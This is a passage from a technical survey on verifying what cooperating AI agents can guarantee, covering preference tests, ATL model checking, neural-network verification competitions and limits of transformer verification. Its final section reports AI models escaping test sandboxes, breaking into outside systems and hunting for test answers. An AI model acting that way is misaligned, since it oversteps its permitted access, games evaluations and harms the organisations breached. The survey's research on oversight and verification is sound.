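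Abels and colleagues tested whether preferences measured in one setting predict strategic behaviour in another. They gave models 24 personas, such as one with strong concern for the environment, and measured the models' preferences with 15 established tests from behavioural economics. The models also played three games in which individual and group interests conflict. For each setting, the researchers estimated how much weight the model gave to its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment.

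They also estimated how far ahead the models planned, how heavily they discounted the future, how precisely they chose, and how often they repeated a move or chose one regardless of its value. The preferences measured by the standard tests did not consistently predict play in the games, but a model of behaviour fitted to one game helped predict choices in the others.

It is probably better to measure an agent's preferences in situations like the one where it will work, but even then the estimated weights may not be its real values. An agent that cooperates may care about its partner, expect a favour in return or misunderstand what the partner will do.

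### Changing the game to learn more

An observer who can change the rules can learn things that watching the same equilibrium would never reveal. In the password exchange, A's owner could test B against a partner that always sends its true password, and vary the fine for cheating. If B is honest when the fine is 4 points and cheats when it is 2, the most B would give up to get sole access instead of a completed exchange is between 2 and 4 points. If B is honest even without a fine, the owner can offer a bonus for cheating and raise it until B cheats.

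To learn A's preferences over results that honest exchanges never produce, the tester has to make those results possible. For example, the tester could pair A with a test partner that always sends false passwords. Once A knows what to expect, it would send false passwords too if it wants a fair swap, but would go on sending true ones if it wants B to have the data. An indifferent A might do either, so the tester would still need an assumption about how indifferent agents behave, or evidence that A responds systematically to changes in the fine.

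For language models, the most informative experiment would be to predict these switching points before measuring them. Researchers would make separate predictions from a model's stated preferences, its choices between pairs of outcomes, and its play in other games, then test all three on new games in which the choices have consequences. Each test would need to vary the order and wording of the options and whether the model reasons before choosing, because each can change the result. The predictions should also be more accurate than simply assuming that the model will repeat its most common action.

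If a model's switching point stays between fines of 2 and 4 points under all these variations, a verifier can use that range in a robust check. If the switching point moves from one end of the scale to the other when the options swap places, a guarantee should not rely on that preference.

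## What can be computed when agents see only part of the situation

Knowing what A and B want does not settle what they can guarantee when they see only part of the situation. In the earlier variant of the password exchange where A cannot test B's password, A should confirm its own password if B was honest and change it if B cheated. A has four possible strategies:

| If B was honest | If B cheated | Does it work in both states? | Can A follow it? |
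|---|---|---|---|
| confirm | confirm | no | yes |
| confirm | change | yes | no |
| change | confirm | no | no |
| change | change | no | yes |

A strategy is uniform if it gives the same action in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. The strategy in the second row is the only one that works in both states, but it is not uniform, because A would have to know whether B cheated. A model checker that did not require uniformity would report a guarantee that A's owner could never use. For an agent with memory, a uniform strategy gives the same action after any two histories that looked the same to the agent at every step.

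### Having a strategy and knowing which one it is

Suppose B was honest. "Always confirm" is uniform and works from the actual state, so A has what logicians call objective ability to complete the exchange. Subjective ability requires one strategy that works from every state the coalition considers possible. A has objective ability in both states but subjective ability in neither. *E-voting, Card Games, and Drone Teams* (Kurpiewski, 2025) uses the subjective version and compares it to a card game in which a player needs a strategy that wins whatever cards the opponents hold. Owners also need their agents to have subjective ability, because an agent with only objective ability must guess which strategy will work.

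An agent that sees only part of the situation can sometimes still guarantee an outcome, but in a way that harms someone else. In Kurpiewski's voting example, a coercer wants a voter either to choose candidate 1 or to be punished, but sees the vote only if the voter hands over proof. The coercer can guarantee this by punishing any voter who does not prove a vote for candidate 1. However, it cannot guarantee that only disobedient voters are punished, because it cannot tell obedient and disobedient voters apart when they withhold proof.

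A coalition's strategy must work from every state that at least one member considers possible. The members must also settle on the same strategy. If A and B need to merge their datasets but any format will do, they succeed if both choose *x* or both choose *y*, but fail if A chooses *x* and B chooses *y*. A guarantee in ATL means only that a suitable joint strategy exists, so someone still has to tell the agents which one to use.

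### Unlimited memory makes the problem undecidable

The difficulty of checking an ATL guarantee in a given model depends on what the agents can remember:

| What the agents remember | Difficulty of the check |
|---|---|
| every past observation, in coalitions of two or more | undecidable |
| every past observation, for one agent alone | decidable |
| every past observation, if each agent sees everything the next one sees | decidable |
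| only the present observation | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| a fixed number of memory settings | within Δ₂ᴾ for a fixed number of agents |

Δ₂ᴾ is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time with a solver for NP problems. The last row follows from the one above it, because a modeller can add the memory settings to the states and let each agent's actions update them. For combined goals in ATL\*, the check for memoryless agents is PSPACE-complete.

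Alur and colleagues announced the undecidability result in 2002, based on unpublished work. Dima and Ţiplea (2011), in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*, gave the first published proof. The proof uses Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. No program can correctly decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will ever halt. For each machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a three-agent game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly when the machine never halts. A program that could check every such guarantee could therefore decide halting for every Turing machine, so no such program exists.

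The game has finitely many states, so no single state can hold the whole tape. Instead, each play follows one spot on the tape, either a cell or the boundary between two cells, and agent 3 chooses the spot. Agent 1 cannot tell a cell from the boundary to its right, and agent 2 cannot tell that boundary from the next cell. When the head should move right, this happens:

1. In the play that follows the cell under the head, agent 1 must name the machine's correct move to avoid the error state.
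2. Agent 1 cannot tell this play from the one that follows the boundary to the right, so it names the same move there.
3. In the boundary play, agent 2 must now repeat the move to avoid the error state.
4. Agent 2 cannot tell the boundary play from the one that follows the next cell, so it names the same move there too, and that cell receives the head.

Agents 1 and 2 swap roles for moves to the left. To avoid the error state in every play, their strategies must reproduce the machine's computation cell by cell. If the machine halts, one of them has no correct move to name, and some play ends in the error state.

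The construction needs two agents with different views. Kurpiewski notes that the problem becomes decidable for individual agents. Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018), in *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, proved that it is also decidable for hierarchical observation, where the agents form an order and each sees at least as much as the next. This could describe a supervisor that sees everything its subordinates see, but not the password exchange, where each agent knows whether its own password is genuine and the other does not. *Model-Checking Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Strategies Based on Common Knowledge is Undecidable* shows that the problem remains undecidable for agents with perfect recall that act in step, even if they base every choice on what the coalition commonly knows.

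Undecidability rules out a method that works for every system, but a verifier may still be able to check a particular one. *Reasoning About Decidability of Strategic Logics with Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall* presents a procedure that looks for parts of a model where the check is decidable, then combines the results to approximate an answer for the whole model. Real agents also have finite memory. A language-model agent can use only the part of its record that fits in its context, so in principle its memory has a finite number of possible states. The practical obstacle for such agents is that there are far too many states to list.

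### How a short description hides an enormous model

The complexity classes in the last table assume that the verifier is given a list of every state. Designers normally write a short description with yes-or-no variables instead, and *n* variables can produce 2ⁿ states. Partial observation adds to the problem because the strategies also become enormous. If an agent sees 20 of the variables, a memoryless strategy must specify an action for each of 1,048,576 possible observations. With two actions, the agent has 2^1,048,576 memoryless strategies.

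He, Mittelmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems*, worked out in October 2026 what this does to the difficulty of the check. Their results for memoryless strategies are:

| What the verifier checks | With every state listed | With a short description |
|---|---|---|
| one-step guarantee, objective | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| one-step guarantee, subjective | between NP and Δ₂ᴾ | P^NEXP-complete |
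| ATL guarantee | Δ₂ᴾ-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| ATL\* guarantee | PSPACE-complete | P^NEXP-complete |
| formula with several named strategies | PSPACE-complete | AEXP(poly)-complete |

P^NEXP means polynomial time with a solver for problems whose solutions can be exponentially long. AEXP(poly) means exponential time with a polynomial number of switches between "there is" and "for every". When agents observe everything, checking an ATL guarantee from a short description is EXPTIME-complete. An earlier paper placed the partial-observation version in NEXP, but He and colleagues found errors in both halves of its proof.

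The first two rows differ because of what the coalition has to know. An objective one-step guarantee depends only on the actions in the actual state, while a subjective one requires a plan that also works in every other state that some member considers possible. Agent 2 may see something different in each of the states that agent 1 cannot tell apart, so the plan may need a separate action for agent 2 in exponentially many cases.

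### Joint witnesses with partial observation

The last row of the table covers joint witnesses. He and colleagues extend SLK, an epistemic version of Strategy Logic, so that a formula can assign strategies to some agents and leave the others free. The formula for the owners' request in the password exchange is then much the same as in ordinary Strategy Logic, except that it leaves an agent free when that agent departs from the plan.

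This check is in PSPACE when the model lists every state, so whether a joint witness exists is decidable under partial observation if the strategies are memoryless. The verifier can also add knowledge operators to require that the agents know the profile works. But a joint witness may need memory even when agents see everything, as the example of the archive and the exit showed, so a search limited to memoryless strategies can miss one unless the modeller adds the necessary memory to the states.

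An existing program, MCMAS-SLK, handles the original SLK, which also allows several named strategies. In SLK, however, every agent, including one that departs from the plan, must follow a uniform memoryless strategy. Such a check could show that A is safe from a B with no memory and a limited view, but it could not show that A is safe from a B that keeps records or sees more than the model assumes.

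### Upper and lower bounds

When agents do not see everything, growing a set of states backwards from the goal, as in the search for a joint witness, can leave out states from which they are certain to succeed. Suppose an agent walks from a lobby into room 1 and from there to its goal. Room 2 looks the same as room 1 but does not lead to the goal, and the agent cannot reach it from the lobby. The agent is certain to succeed, but the checker does not add room 1 to the set, because an agent that sees only "a room" might be in room 2. Without room 1 in the set, the checker never adds the lobby either.

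Kurpiewski replaces the exact check with two easier ones, an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound treats the coalition as if it saw everything. If the coalition cannot secure its goal even then, it has no guarantee. The lower bound works backwards and, roughly, requires each stage to succeed from every state linked to the present one by a chain in which each state looks the same as the next to at least one member. If the coalition passes this test, it has a guarantee. If it fails the lower test but passes the upper one, as in the room example, the question remains open. The lower bound misses strategies that depend on an agent remembering what it has been doing.

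For single agents, both tests take time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. For larger coalitions, the lower test is still hard in the worst case, and it takes less computation than the exact check only if the chains connect few states. Both bounds also hold for agents with unlimited memory, so they can settle some cases of the undecidable problem.

Kurpiewski tested the method on the end of a hand of bridge, asking whether one player has a winning strategy. An exact check with the model checker MCMAS took 2.4 hours for a deal with 346 states and exceeded the 48-hour limit for deals with about 13,000 states. The bounds settled the question for a deal with 70 million states in about 75 minutes, most of it spent building the model. The bounds agreed in every deal of the standard game that the program completed.

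The bounds were conclusive less often in other tests. For an absent-minded player, they were conclusive for 80% of deals with about 53,000 states. For drones with imprecise position readings, they were never conclusive, even on a map with only 330 states. Kurpiewski therefore also tried a method that starts with a strategy that uses hidden information, then removes the choices that depend on it. For a coalition of two drones, this produced a uniform strategy in 60% of cases on a small map and 40% on a larger one with about 31,000 states.

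Another program searches directly for uniform strategies and discards partial strategies that are clearly worse than others. In a benchmark where workers from two castles try to defeat a third, it took 45 minutes with seven workers and exceeded its four-hour limit with eight. MCMAS took more than three and a half hours with four workers.

Verifiers can also shrink the model by merging states. For bridge, Kurpiewski treated low cards as interchangeable, as many human players do. This cut the model of the 70-million-state deal to 7 million states, and verification still gave an answer, but merging more cards made the result inconclusive. With a full deck and five cards per player, the reduced models gave conclusive results for only 20% of deals.

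### Simple strategies and language models

NatATL (Natural Alternating-time Temporal Logic) is limited to strategies that can be written as a short list of rules. Each rule pairs a condition with an action, and the agent takes the action of the first rule whose condition is true. The last condition is always true, so some rule applies in every state. For example, A could follow "if B's password passed the test, confirm; otherwise, change". The complexity of a strategy is the total size of its conditions, and the formula ⟨⟨*C*⟩⟩^(≤*k*) φ means that coalition *C* can secure φ with strategies whose complexities add up to at most *k*.

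If the formula is false, the coalition may still have a more complicated strategy that works. For a fixed *k* and memoryless rules, the check takes polynomial time, but the number of candidate strategies grows very quickly with *k*. With eight symbols for writing conditions and three actions, the standard estimate for *k* = 4 is

8¹⁶ × 3⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶ strategies.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) avoids searching through all these candidates by asking a language model for one. Its June 2026 experiments gave Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, the game, the coalition, the goal and the value of *k*. The model returned a list of rules for each agent. The model checker VITAMIN then tested whether the rules were valid, simple enough and certain to secure the goal. If they failed, the language model received an explanation and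 could try again.

The combined system gave the right result for 92% of 1,411 test problems. In 41 of the others, the language model proposed a strategy that the checker rejected. In 72, it found none although an ordinary ATL check showed that a strategy of some complexity existed. Aruta and colleagues left out another 51 problems whose output was cut off or unreadable. Counting these as failures would lower the score to about 89%. None of these errors could produce a false guarantee, because the system accepts a strategy only after VITAMIN has checked it. The ATL check can also establish that no strategy exists, but if it shows that one does and the language model cannot supply it, the question remains open.

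The largest problem had 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and *k* = 100, and took about 200 seconds. NatSTV, a program that searches exhaustively, timed out at 14 states. NatSTV was much faster on the smallest problems. With six states, it took less than a second, while the language model took about 70 seconds. A stronger language model would probably propose better strategies, but it would still have to read the whole game in its prompt, and the checker would have to build the game.

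The games in these tests do not specify what each agent can see, so a rule may depend on a fact hidden from the agent following it. In the password variant at the start of this section, the language model could output "if B was honest, confirm; otherwise, change", and VITAMIN would accept it. The designer can prevent this, and make any list of rules uniform, by letting each agent's conditions mention only facts that the agent can observe.

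### What the tools have solved

*ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a faster tool for combined goals, but the tool assumes that agents see everything. For systems whose runs eventually end, it checked models with over three million states in less than an hour and a half. For systems that run forever, it checked a scheduling problem with 257 states in 21 seconds, while an older program took almost 17 hours. Long formulas remain a problem, and the software that prepares them ran out of resources on a formula with 19 nested "eventually" conditions.

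They also used the tool to model two defenders protecting five servers from an attacker. To imitate partial observation, they limited each defender's responses to those that its monitoring results would justify. The smallest budget that guaranteed a successful defence ranged from 10 to 14, depending on how the defenders judged suspicion. But a defender can still use hidden information to choose among the responses it is allowed, and the limits may rule out responses that a real defender could use. The true minimum could therefore be higher or lower.

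| Method | Test | Largest reported success | Time | Does it enforce partial observation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact check with MCMAS | bridge, one player | 346 states | 2.4 hours | yes |
| Kurpiewski's bounds | bridge, one player | 70 million states | about 75 minutes | yes |
| Kurpiewski's strategy search | castles, workers from two castles | seven workers | 45 minutes | yes |
| Aruta and colleagues' language model and checker | mixed games, 11-agent coalition | 50 states | about 200 seconds | no |
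| ATL\*AS, runs that end | shared counter | over 3 million states | under 1.5 hours | no |

In all these tests, the tools checked one coalition's guarantee at a time, which is not enough when coalitions overlap. Of the approaches in this section, only the versions of Strategy Logic directly express a joint witness for overlapping coalitions.

The approach of Aruta and colleagues could probably be extended to joint witnesses. The language model would propose a profile of strategies, one for each agent, using only facts that the agent can see. The checker would then test each coalition's goal with its members' strategies fixed. If every test succeeded, the profile would be a joint witness. Failing to find such a profile would not prove that none exists.

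To learn whether any of these methods scale to deployed agents, researchers would need to test them on a system in use, such as a group of language-model agents that share a code repository. Their model of the system would have to specify which facts each agent sees, and the request should include at least two goals with overlapping coalitions. The tool would have to return one profile that secures all the goals or show that none exists. Researchers could then raise the number of yes-or-no facts each agent sees from ten to forty, which would raise the number of possible observations from about a thousand to about a trillion, and record the running time and the share of requests left unsettled. If most requests were unsettled at twenty facts, owners could use these guarantees only for small protocols within the system, such as the password exchange.

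## What can be proved about neural networks

A joint witness is a plan that specifies what each agent does in every situation. If an agent follows written rules, a verifier can read the rules and check that they match the agent's part of the plan. If an agent is built on a neural network, its actions depend on the network's weights, a large collection of numbers, and are hard to predict from them. To know that such an agent will follow the plan, the verifier has to prove a property of the network.

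Verifying a network means proving that every input in a stated region gives an output in a stated set. For example, the region might contain every image that differs from a photo of a stop sign by at most 1/255 of the brightness range in each pixel, and the set might contain every output that classifies the image as a stop sign. Testing a million of these images could reveal a mistake but could not prove that the network classifies the rest correctly.

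### A network small enough to check by hand

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, use a tiny network to explain the main methods. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each between 0 and 1. Its neurons apply the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0:

*y*₁ = ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁)

*y*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*z* = ReLU(*y*₁ − *y*₂)

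As an added example, suppose agent A sends its true password whenever *z* is above 0.2, and A's owner wants a proof that A never sends it for these inputs.

The quickest method calculates an interval for each neuron. Here *y*₁ is between 0 and 1 and *y*₂ is between 0 and 2, so *y*₁ − *y*₂ is at most 1, and so is *z*. This bound is too loose to prove the claim because it combines the highest *y*₁ with the lowest *y*₂, and no input produces both. For *y*₁ to be 1, *x*₁ must be 0 and *x*₂ must be 1, and then *y*₂ is also 1.

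The leading verification programs preserve some of the connection between neurons by using sloping lines as bounds. When *s* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*s*) is never more than (*s* + 1)/2. Since *y*₂ equals *x*₁ + *x*₂ for these inputs,

*y*₁ − *y*₂ ≤ (*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1)/2 − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = ½ − 1.5*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ ≤ ½.

This halves the bound on *z*, but 0.5 is still above 0.2. To finish the proof, the verifier splits the inputs into two cases:

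- If *x*₂ ≥ *x*₁, then *y*₁ − *y*₂ = (*x*₂ − *x*₁) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂) = −2*x*₁, which is never positive.
- If *x*₂ < *x*₁, then *y*₁ = 0 and *y*₁ − *y*₂ = −(*x*₁ + *x*₂), which is never positive either.

So *z* is always 0, and A never sends the password.

Only *y*₁ needed a split, because the bounds had already shown that *x*₁ + *x*₂ is never negative. Each neuron that the bounds leave unsettled can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion. Tighter bounds save time by settling more neurons in advance.

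### Why some networks will always be hard

*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verification problem is NP-complete for networks with a fixed number of inputs. More precisely, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it, but no known method can always quickly find one or show that none exists.

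A benchmark described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, shows where the difficulty comes from. It turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks. Each puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions such as "*p* or *q* or not *r*". One way to build such a network gives each variable an input between 0 and 1 and each condition a neuron. For the condition above, the neuron is

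ReLU(*r* − *p* − *q*),

which equals 1 when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. Other neurons detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because *x* − ReLU(2*x* − 1) is positive for those inputs and zero at both ends. A verifier that can tell whether any input keeps all these quantities at zero has solved the puzzle. A fast method for every ReLU network would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

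NP-completeness describes the worst cases, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. In 2026, four programs correctly solved all 100 of the benchmark's puzzles, which had up to 100 variables. The result covers one pass through a network built from ReLU and similar piecewise-linear functions, but not agents that act indefinitely or transformers that read texts of unlimited length.

### What verifiers can handle

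Researchers compare verification programs each year at VNN-COMP. Each test, or instance, combines a network, a claim and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the previous year's results.

| | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks in the regular and extended tracks | 16 and 9 | 24 and 6 |
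| Programs ranked | 7 | 13 |
| Largest network | 138 million parameters | 138 million parameters |
| Regular instances solved by the winner | 2,575 | 3,164 of 3,373 (94%) |
| Wrong or unsupported answers, all programs | 62 or 495, depending on the rule for rounding | 1,135, including 955 from one program |

The same program, α,β-CROWN, won both years. The regular track had more benchmarks in 2026, so the rise in instances solved does not measure the program's improvement. The 94% depends on the mix of tests, since nearly a third of the instances came from a single benchmark with very small networks. Without that benchmark, the share falls to about 91%.

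The winner's results on individual benchmarks show that size is a poor guide to difficulty:

| Task | Parameters | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| classifying sentences | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| avoiding aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| classifying images with a small transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| classifying images with a convolutional network | 3.6 million | 177 of 200 |
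| classifying images with VGGNet16 | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet16, but the winner solved a smaller share of the transformer instances. One reason is that the transformer benchmark's designers had already removed claims that a simple method could prove. Transformers also use more complicated functions than ReLU. The size of the input region matters too, and some VGGNet16 claims let only one pixel vary.

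A program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer instances, although it came tenth overall. The benchmark's designers had filtered out claims with easy counterexamples, and no program found a counterexample to any of the 200, so a program that answered "proved" every time would have received full marks. ACT may have had a better method for these networks, but its score alone is not enough to show that.

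Errors matter more in verification than in most software competitions, because an owner may rely on a proof without testing further. One program, Agate, made 955 errors, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Among the established programs, NeuralSAT had 94 errors, nnenum had 58, and the winner had one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances with no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

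Kaulen and colleagues found that a counterexample could disprove a claim on one computer but not on another, because computers round intermediate results differently. Accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth raised the 2025 error count from 62 to 495, because one program's near miss then counted against another program's proof. The 2026 rules gave credit for near misses without counting them against proofs. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic may still prove a claim that narrowly fails on the computer that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like programs to supply proofs that separate software can check.

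Language models are much larger than any of these networks. Qwen3-32B, the open-weight model that proposed strategies in one of the tests in the last section, has about 32 billion parameters, over 200 times as many as VGGNet16 and over 400,000 times as many as the competition's small transformers.

The sentence benchmark shows how far current methods can be applied to language. A separate model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network classifies them, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The verifier draws a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of a sentence and checks whether a claim holds at every point inside it. In 2026, 662 of the 1,080 claims were false. A point where a claim fails may not correspond to any real sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof covers the small network but not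 the larger model that produces the numbers.

### Networks that act over time

An agent makes many decisions, and each can change the situation in which it makes the next. Errors in the bounds then build up. Suppose the two-neuron network remembers its last output and adds it to the next calculation:

*z*ₜ = ReLU(*y*₁ − *y*₂ + *z*ₜ₋₁), starting from *z*₀ = 0.

The true output is always 0, because *y*₁ − *y*₂ is never positive. But the interval bound on *z* rises to 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. Case-splitting still gives the exact answer, though every step can add new cases.

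*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) extended network verification to groups of agents. Hosseini and colleagues describe it as covering agents whose networks have no memory and claims about a limited number of steps. Their own method allows several agents with memory, each of which sees only part of an environment that may respond in different ways. The verifier takes the trained networks as given and checks whether a temporal claim holds on every possible path.

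If the claim concerns a fixed number of steps, the problem is decidable. The verifier writes one set of equations and inequalities for each step, with yes-or-no variables for the ReLU cases, and gives them to an optimisation program. If the claim has no time limit, such as "the agent never sends a false password", the problem is undecidable in general. Some cases are still solvable:

- To prove an "always" claim, the verifier can look for a set of states that contains every starting state and that no step can leave. If the claim is true throughout this set, it is true forever.
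- To disprove an "eventually" claim, the verifier can look for a path that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal. The system could repeat that loop forever.

The searches stop after a set number of steps, so they may return no answer.

The experiments used much smaller networks than the competition did. In one, the agent had to keep a pole balanced on a cart. The program showed within 12 seconds that a network with two recurrent layers of 16 units would always keep the pole within each of four limits. For a network with one layer of 32 units, the program reached the 10,000-second time limit on two of the four checks. The proofs apply to a simplified version of the task, because the researchers replaced the curved functions in its physics with straight-line approximations.

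In a moon-landing task, the network had two recurrent layers of 32 units. Bounds alone settled every claim about the first two steps in about a tenth of a second. From the fourth step on, every claim needed the exact method. Claims about the tenth step took 396 to 553 seconds, compared with 1,392 to 2,241 seconds for the researchers' earlier method. The largest group had four agents, each with two recurrent layers of eight units, moving towards landmarks. The claims about this group concerned only one agent's goal and covered at most nine steps. The running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps.

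This method could probably test a joint witness, but it cannot find one because it does not search for strategies. The test would use the trained networks as the fixed strategies and let the environment choose the other agents' actions. The password exchange would need three such tests, one for each coalition with a goal.

### Language models as general-purpose computers

Most language models are transformers, which use attention to combine information from all the text so far. Jiang and colleagues cite proofs that transformers are Turing-complete if they can write out intermediate steps before answering. This means that a suitable transformer can carry out any computation that a computer with unlimited memory can.

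No general verifier can exist for idealised transformers that use intermediate steps. Someone could construct such a transformer to simulate any given program and send a password if the program halts. Verifying that the transformer never sends the password would then require determining whether the program halts, and no method can do this for every program. Even without intermediate steps, verifying transformers that read inputs of unlimited length is undecidable.

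The proofs of Turing-completeness allow unlimited working text, and some also let the numbers inside the transformer become more precise as the text grows. A deployed model has limits on both, so the obstacle is again the number of cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A practical verifier would have to cover huge numbers of prompts at once, as the proof for the two-neuron network covered infinitely many inputs in two cases.

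### Replacing transformers with simpler models

One way to reason about many texts at once is to replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. Jiang and colleagues use C-RASP, a small programming language based on counting, which other researchers developed to describe what transformers can learn. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets match:

1. Count the opening and closing brackets so far.
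2. Record a violation if there are ever more closing brackets than opening ones.
3. Accept the text if it has no violations and the two counts are equal at the end.

An owner could use the same kind of count to require that an agent never release more passwords than it has received.

The verifier translates C-RASP programs into Lustre, a language for control systems, and uses an existing model checker to compare them. It can prove that two programs accept exactly the same texts, or that one accepts only texts the other accepts, for texts of any length. Some questions about C-RASP are undecidable, so the checker cannot always reach a result.

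In one test, a search program looked for a simpler equivalent of each of 18 reference programs. It found one for 15 of them within the 300-second limit, and checking took 10 to 91 seconds in total for each. The tasks were small, such as deciding whether a text contains more *a*'s than *b*'s. The programs did not come from trained transformers, so the proofs do not apply to any language model. To transfer a proof to a model, someone would have to show that the model and the program always behave alike, which is another verification problem.

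In *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) describe a method for extracting a weighted automaton from a transformer with one layer. A weighted automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that assigns each text a number, such as its probability. They first rewrite the transformer's attention calculation as a network that reads one token at a time and keeps running totals. (Their formula divides by one of these totals twice, but removing the second division corrects it.) They then list the outputs for every pair of short texts joined together and look for a small automaton that reproduces the list.

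With a realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2.5 billion texts of up to two tokens, so the list has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tried the method on real transformers because the list grows so large.

One proposed statistical test checks whether a model's outputs follow nearly the same distribution as a known automaton's. Passing it would not rule out rare failures. Even if the absolute differences in output probability sum to at most 0.01, the model could be half a percentage point more likely than the automaton to send a false password.

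### What would it mean to verify a preference?

These results involve two obstacles, and claims about preferences add another:

| Obstacle | Where it arises | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Computational cost | networks of a fixed size | better algorithms, more computing power or smaller input regions |
| Undecidability | agents that run forever and transformers with unlimited text | a limit on the number of steps or the length of the text |
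| No formal specification | claims about what a trained agent prefers | a definition of the preference in terms of the network's inputs and outputs |

A verifier needs an input region and an output set. The statement "B prefers a fair exchange to cheating" does not specify either one, and faster verifiers would not remove this last obstacle.

Many developers train a reward network, which gives outcomes or answers a score meant to reflect what people prefer. They could then ask a verifier to prove that the network is robust, for example that small changes to an input *x* never change its score *r*(*x*) by more than 0.1:

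|*r*(*x*′) − *r*(*x*)| ≤ 0.1, for every *x*′ close to *x*.

This proof would not show that the scores represent the right preference. Reversing the sign of every score produces a network with the same robustness and the opposite preferences. A network that gives every outcome the same score is perfectly robust and represents no preference. In the exchange with a fine, one network might score B's sole access at 2 and another at 6. Both could be robust, but B would be honest with payoffs from the first network and cheat with payoffs from the second.

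A more useful claim would compare two outcomes. With a fine of 2 points, B prefers honesty to cheating an honest A if

*r*(both have access) > *r*(only B has access) − 2.

The format that VNN-COMP introduced in 2026 can express claims that use the same network twice, so a verifier could check this inequality for every pair of inputs in two stated regions. The regions would be easy to define if the network's inputs included two yes-or-no values recording who has access. If the network reads a transcript, someone would have to define the set of all transcripts in which only B has access, including those where B hides or misrepresents this, and no one has a formula for that set. A proof would also apply only to the reward network, and the agent trained with it might have learned to pursue something else.

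### What would change this picture

The most useful advance would be a proof about the behaviour of a working language-model agent. Suppose A uses an open-weight model with several billion parameters and B may send it up to ten messages of 100 tokens each. The proof would show that A never sends its true password to anyone but the trusted intermediary, whatever B writes. It would cover the arithmetic of the hardware in use and include a certificate that separate software can check. A's owner could then rely on A in this exchange without knowing its preferences.

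Preferences lack a formal definition that also predicts behaviour in new situations. With such a definition, a verifier would have a precise claim to prove, for example that a fine of 2 points is enough to stop agent B from cheating on every input in a stated region.

In the meantime, owners can often leave the language model unverified and limit what it can do. A's owner could store the password in a small conventional program whose only action is to deposit it with the intermediary. The language model could control when the deposit happens but would never see the password. A verifier could then prove that A's owner is protected whatever either language model does, as long as the intermediary works correctly. This would not guarantee that the exchange takes place, because A's model might never trigger the deposit.

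## Whether the model matches the agents in use

A proof about the small deposit program would cover only the actions in the verifier's model. If B could reach the password by a route missing from the model, the proof would still be correct, but A's owner could lose its data.

Take the deposit plan from the password exchange, which secures the shared goal and both individual goals in the model. Suppose the real system also contains one of these:

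- Shared notes: A writes its password in its working notes, in a folder that B can read.
- A third agent: C handles security for A's company and can replace the company's password at any time.

| What the real system contains | Both eventually get access | B never has access without A | A never has access without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| only what is in the model | guaranteed | guaranteed | guaranteed |
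| shared notes | guaranteed | fails | guaranteed |
| agent C | fails | guaranteed | fails |

With the shared notes, B can keep its own password and read A's. The shared goal still holds because it only has to hold when both agents follow the plan, and reading the notes is not part of B's plan. C can break B's guarantee by replacing the password after the exchange, because B then loses access while A keeps its access. If C replaces the password every time A deposits it, the intermediary never holds two genuine passwords and the exchange never happens.

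The deposit program would close the first gap by hiding the password from A's language model, but it would not stop C.

### Missing actions

Giving an outsider extra actions in the model makes the check stricter, so a plan that passes is still safe. Leaving out an action that the outsider has can produce a false guarantee. For the coalition, the agents that follow the plan, a missing action can only hide a better plan. But if the model includes an action that a member cannot perform, for instance because another agent has locked the file, the plan may depend on it. A verifier should therefore include any action an outsider might have, but only those coalition actions that the members are known to be able to perform.

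*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes cases from July 2026 in which evaluators wrongly assumed that agents could not reach the internet. An OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test escaped its closed test environment through an unknown software flaw. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. In 3 of 141,006 other test runs, Anthropic's Claude models got out through a configuration error and accessed the systems of three organisations. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three in which a model got out.

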